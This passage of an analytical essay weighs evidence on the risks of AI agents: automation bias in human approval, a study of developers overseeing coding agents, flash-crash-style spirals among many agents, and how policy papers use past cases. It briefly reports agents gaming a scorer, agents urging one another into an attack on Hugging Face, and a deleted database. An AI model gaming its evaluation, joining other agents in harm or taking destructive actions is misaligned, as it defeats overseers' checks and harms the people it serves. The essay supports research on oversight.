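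The older evidence is fairly strong in its own fields. It seems reasonable to lower its rating by one level because it comes from different people and systems, and by another because most of the studies did not measure actual damage. That would leave low certainty about how much damage approval steps fail to prevent. The narrower claim that people will approve some harmful actions deserves more confidence.

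*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) now provides some direct evidence too. It reports interviews, held in July and August 2025, with 17 developers who regularly used software agents. This is the kind of qualitative evidence that Khosrowi recommends. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched an agent work. When they reviewed the results, they often skimmed, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. The researchers saw signs of automation bias when developers worked with unfamiliar technology. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but did not know Go well enough to judge it.

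But other findings weaken the premise that nothing offsets automation bias. One developer read and approved every line for serious work, and another sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a colleague's. Developers also did much of their checking before the agent started, by agreeing on plans with it, dividing the work into small pieces and listing things it must never delete. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made live monitoring less necessary, so skipping it may have been sensible.

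The study cannot show how often developers missed harmful actions, because they can't report mistakes they never noticed. Its 17 participants were experienced and worked at mostly well-resourced companies, so they don't represent other users well. The researchers expect other users to have more trouble, which is plausible but untested. Agents have also taken on longer tasks since 2025, which makes leaving them unwatched riskier. Still, the finding is consistent with other direct evidence, such as the fall in human code review that He and colleagues measured at one company.

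Together, the old and new evidence gives good reason to expect that approval steps will miss some harmful actions, but it doesn't establish how often. It would be wrong to apply the 26 per cent increase in wrong decisions from the clinical studies to people using coding agents.

Without waiting for an accident, a company could measure how often its staff approve harmful requests from an agent. It could run the agent in a copy of its systems, add a few harmful requests to the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones staff approve. Any harmful action that needs approval has to pass through staff review, so this is the kind of late stage at which Steel would compare mechanisms. The harmful requests would have to be rare, because people may pay more attention when they expect to find one.

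### Many agents and the flash crash

The second test uses the flash crash of May 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another in a spiral of selling. People sometimes infer that large numbers of AI agents could set off similar spirals.

The account of the crash is mostly well supported. Agents also interact in large numbers in at least some settings, such as OpenAI's July 2026 test. It is less clear how often customers' agents deal with one another, because most documented incidents involve a single agent working for one person or company.

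The premise that the mechanism works the same way has the least evidence. A spiral continues only if each action causes enough further actions. Suppose each action by an agent leads other agents to take *r* similar actions on average. One initial action then produces a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + … actions, counting itself. The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1.1, the total keeps growing until something stops it, and the fiftieth round of reactions alone contains more than 100 actions.

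Trading records allow researchers to study such reactions in detail, but there seem to be no comparable measurements for agents in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether agents would be more or less prone to such reactions than trading programs. The selling program in 2010 ignored the price, whereas a language-model agent might notice an absurd price and stop. But thousands of agents running on the same model might all misread a situation in the same way.

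The attack on Hugging Face provides some direct evidence that agents can draw one another into harmful behaviour. Most of the agents that had spent hours on the message board joined in, and one that had stopped resumed when another urged it to. But nearly all of these agents ran on the same research model and were working on the same set of tasks. They might also have joined without encouragement.

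It is also uncertain whether anything would stop a spiral. Language-model agents usually take seconds or minutes for each step, so people have more time to intervene than they did in the 2010 flash crash. But an automatic pause on the exchange helped stop that crash, and many of the systems that agents use have nothing similar.

The flash crash is therefore a good source of hypotheses about agents but weak support for a prediction. Researchers could test the idea by putting agents in a simulated market, introducing one strange event and measuring *r* with different numbers of agents and different mixes of models.

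### Knight Capital or Waymo

People can cite Knight Capital to argue that autonomous systems are dangerous, or Waymo's low crash rates to argue the opposite. Both accounts can be accurate and still give a misleading picture of automation as a whole.

Suppose ten fields have replaced human decisions with automated ones, and harm rose in four, fell in four and stayed the same in two. A critic could write about three of the fields where harm rose, and an enthusiast could write about three where it fell. Both articles would be accurate, but a reader who saw only one of them could not tell that harm rose in 40 per cent of the fields.

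A systematic review would make this kind of selection much harder. The reviewers would:

1. Publish their question and methods before looking at any results. The question might be whether harm rises when software takes actions that people used to take, without approval for each one.
2. List every field where this has happened, including those with no famous accident.
3. Ask people who do not know the results to rate how closely each field resembles the use of agents.
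4. Search for all studies that compare harm with and without automation, including those that found no difference.
5. Have two people independently record the amount of use, the comparison and the outcome from each study.
6. Report how much the results vary as well as the average.

Rating similarity separately matters because reviewers could easily dismiss a field as irrelevant after seeing an inconvenient result. The review still could not supply a rate for agents, because there may be only a dozen or so suitable fields and none would match agents closely. But it might find, for example, that harm declined mainly where an independent body investigated accidents. That would suggest which supporting factors to look for when companies deploy agents.

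### How two papers use past cases

Two widely discussed papers on agents use cases from other fields, and they differ in how much they rest on them.

Chan and colleagues mostly use past cases to suggest hypotheses. They write that a rent-setting algorithm "might have" contributed significantly to higher US rents, and they acknowledge conflicting evidence on many of the harms attributed to social media. They also describe a program that learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned a high score without finishing the race, and they warn that similar behaviour could be very harmful in finance or health care. Those settings are very different from a video game, but they claim only that such harm could happen. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool their scorer in 2026 are much more direct evidence of the risk.

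They use their cases to predict what companies will do, as well as to illustrate. They argue that repeated cycles of deployment and failure suggest companies will probably deploy more agentic systems in line with industry interests. The prediction rests on selected cases, and they do not count the systems that companies held back. Companies did go on to deploy agents widely, but one correct prediction is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

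In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue mainly from an analysis of how different levels of autonomy affect values such as safety and privacy. Their conclusion also cites a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people realised the warning was wrong by checking it against other systems. They call such precedents "clearly linked to our findings" and write that history "demonstrates" that even well-engineered autonomous systems can make catastrophic errors.

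This goes beyond illustration, and the case does not fully support it. The computers produced a warning, but people still controlled the weapons and decided how to respond. The error also did not end in catastrophe. The case is good evidence that human checks can catch a dangerous machine error, but opposite cases are easy to find. The crew of the USS Vincennes, for example, shot down an airliner despite correct information from their system. Together, the two cases show that people sometimes correct machines and sometimes wrongly overrule them, but not which is more common.

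The paper's broader claim that risks increase with autonomy may still be right. But it depends on the researchers' analysis of values, and the nuclear example adds little support for the claim.

### Acting before direct evidence exists

Governments and companies often have to decide before good evidence is available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review supported by around 30 governments, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait, a serious harm may occur before they are ready.

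Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that industries have used such demands to delay regulation, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They conclude that governments should first adopt rules that help people identify and study the risks.

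Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases from other fields, and we know in hindsight that the harm was real. They show that an industry can use calls for evidence to protect itself, but not that such calls are usually insincere or that early regulation is usually right. The main recommendation doesn't depend on either claim, because gathering evidence is useful whether the risk is large or small. Companies also hold much of the evidence that their critics are told to produce.

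In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about restrictions that rest on speculation. They argue that limiting who can build or use powerful AI could concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it.

Resilience has an advantage when evidence is thin because it often works whatever the cause of the harm. A separate backup would have helped PocketOS whether an agent or an employee had deleted its database, so the company did not need to know which was more likely. But resilience is less useful for irreversible harms, such as the exposure of private data, and it might not help at all if developers permanently lost control of a system.

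Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to older technology. They expect it to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. Programmers adopted agents within about two years, so the comparison already looks weak for software. It may be more accurate for hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous and rules are strict.

How much evidence is enough depends on what a measure costs and what it might prevent. Suppose a measure would reliably prevent a harm costing $50 million. If the measure costs $1 million, it is worthwhile on average when the chance of the harm is above 2 per cent. If it costs $40 million, the chance has to be above 80 per cent. Evidence from another field can therefore often justify a cheap precaution, such as a spending limit or a delay before deletions take effect, but seldom a ban on a whole class of useful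 agents, unless the possible harm is far larger.

Uuk and colleagues take a similar view of loss of control. They write that, because the harm could be irreversible, weak evidence is "not grounds for inaction". They favour sustained investment in better tests and advise regulators not to divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

Policies that produce evidence are less disputed. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, including Narayanan, argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. Their proposals include incentives to evaluate models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. For agents, regulators could start by asking the largest developers to test how often users approve harmful actions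 and to publish the results in enough detail for others to repeat the test.
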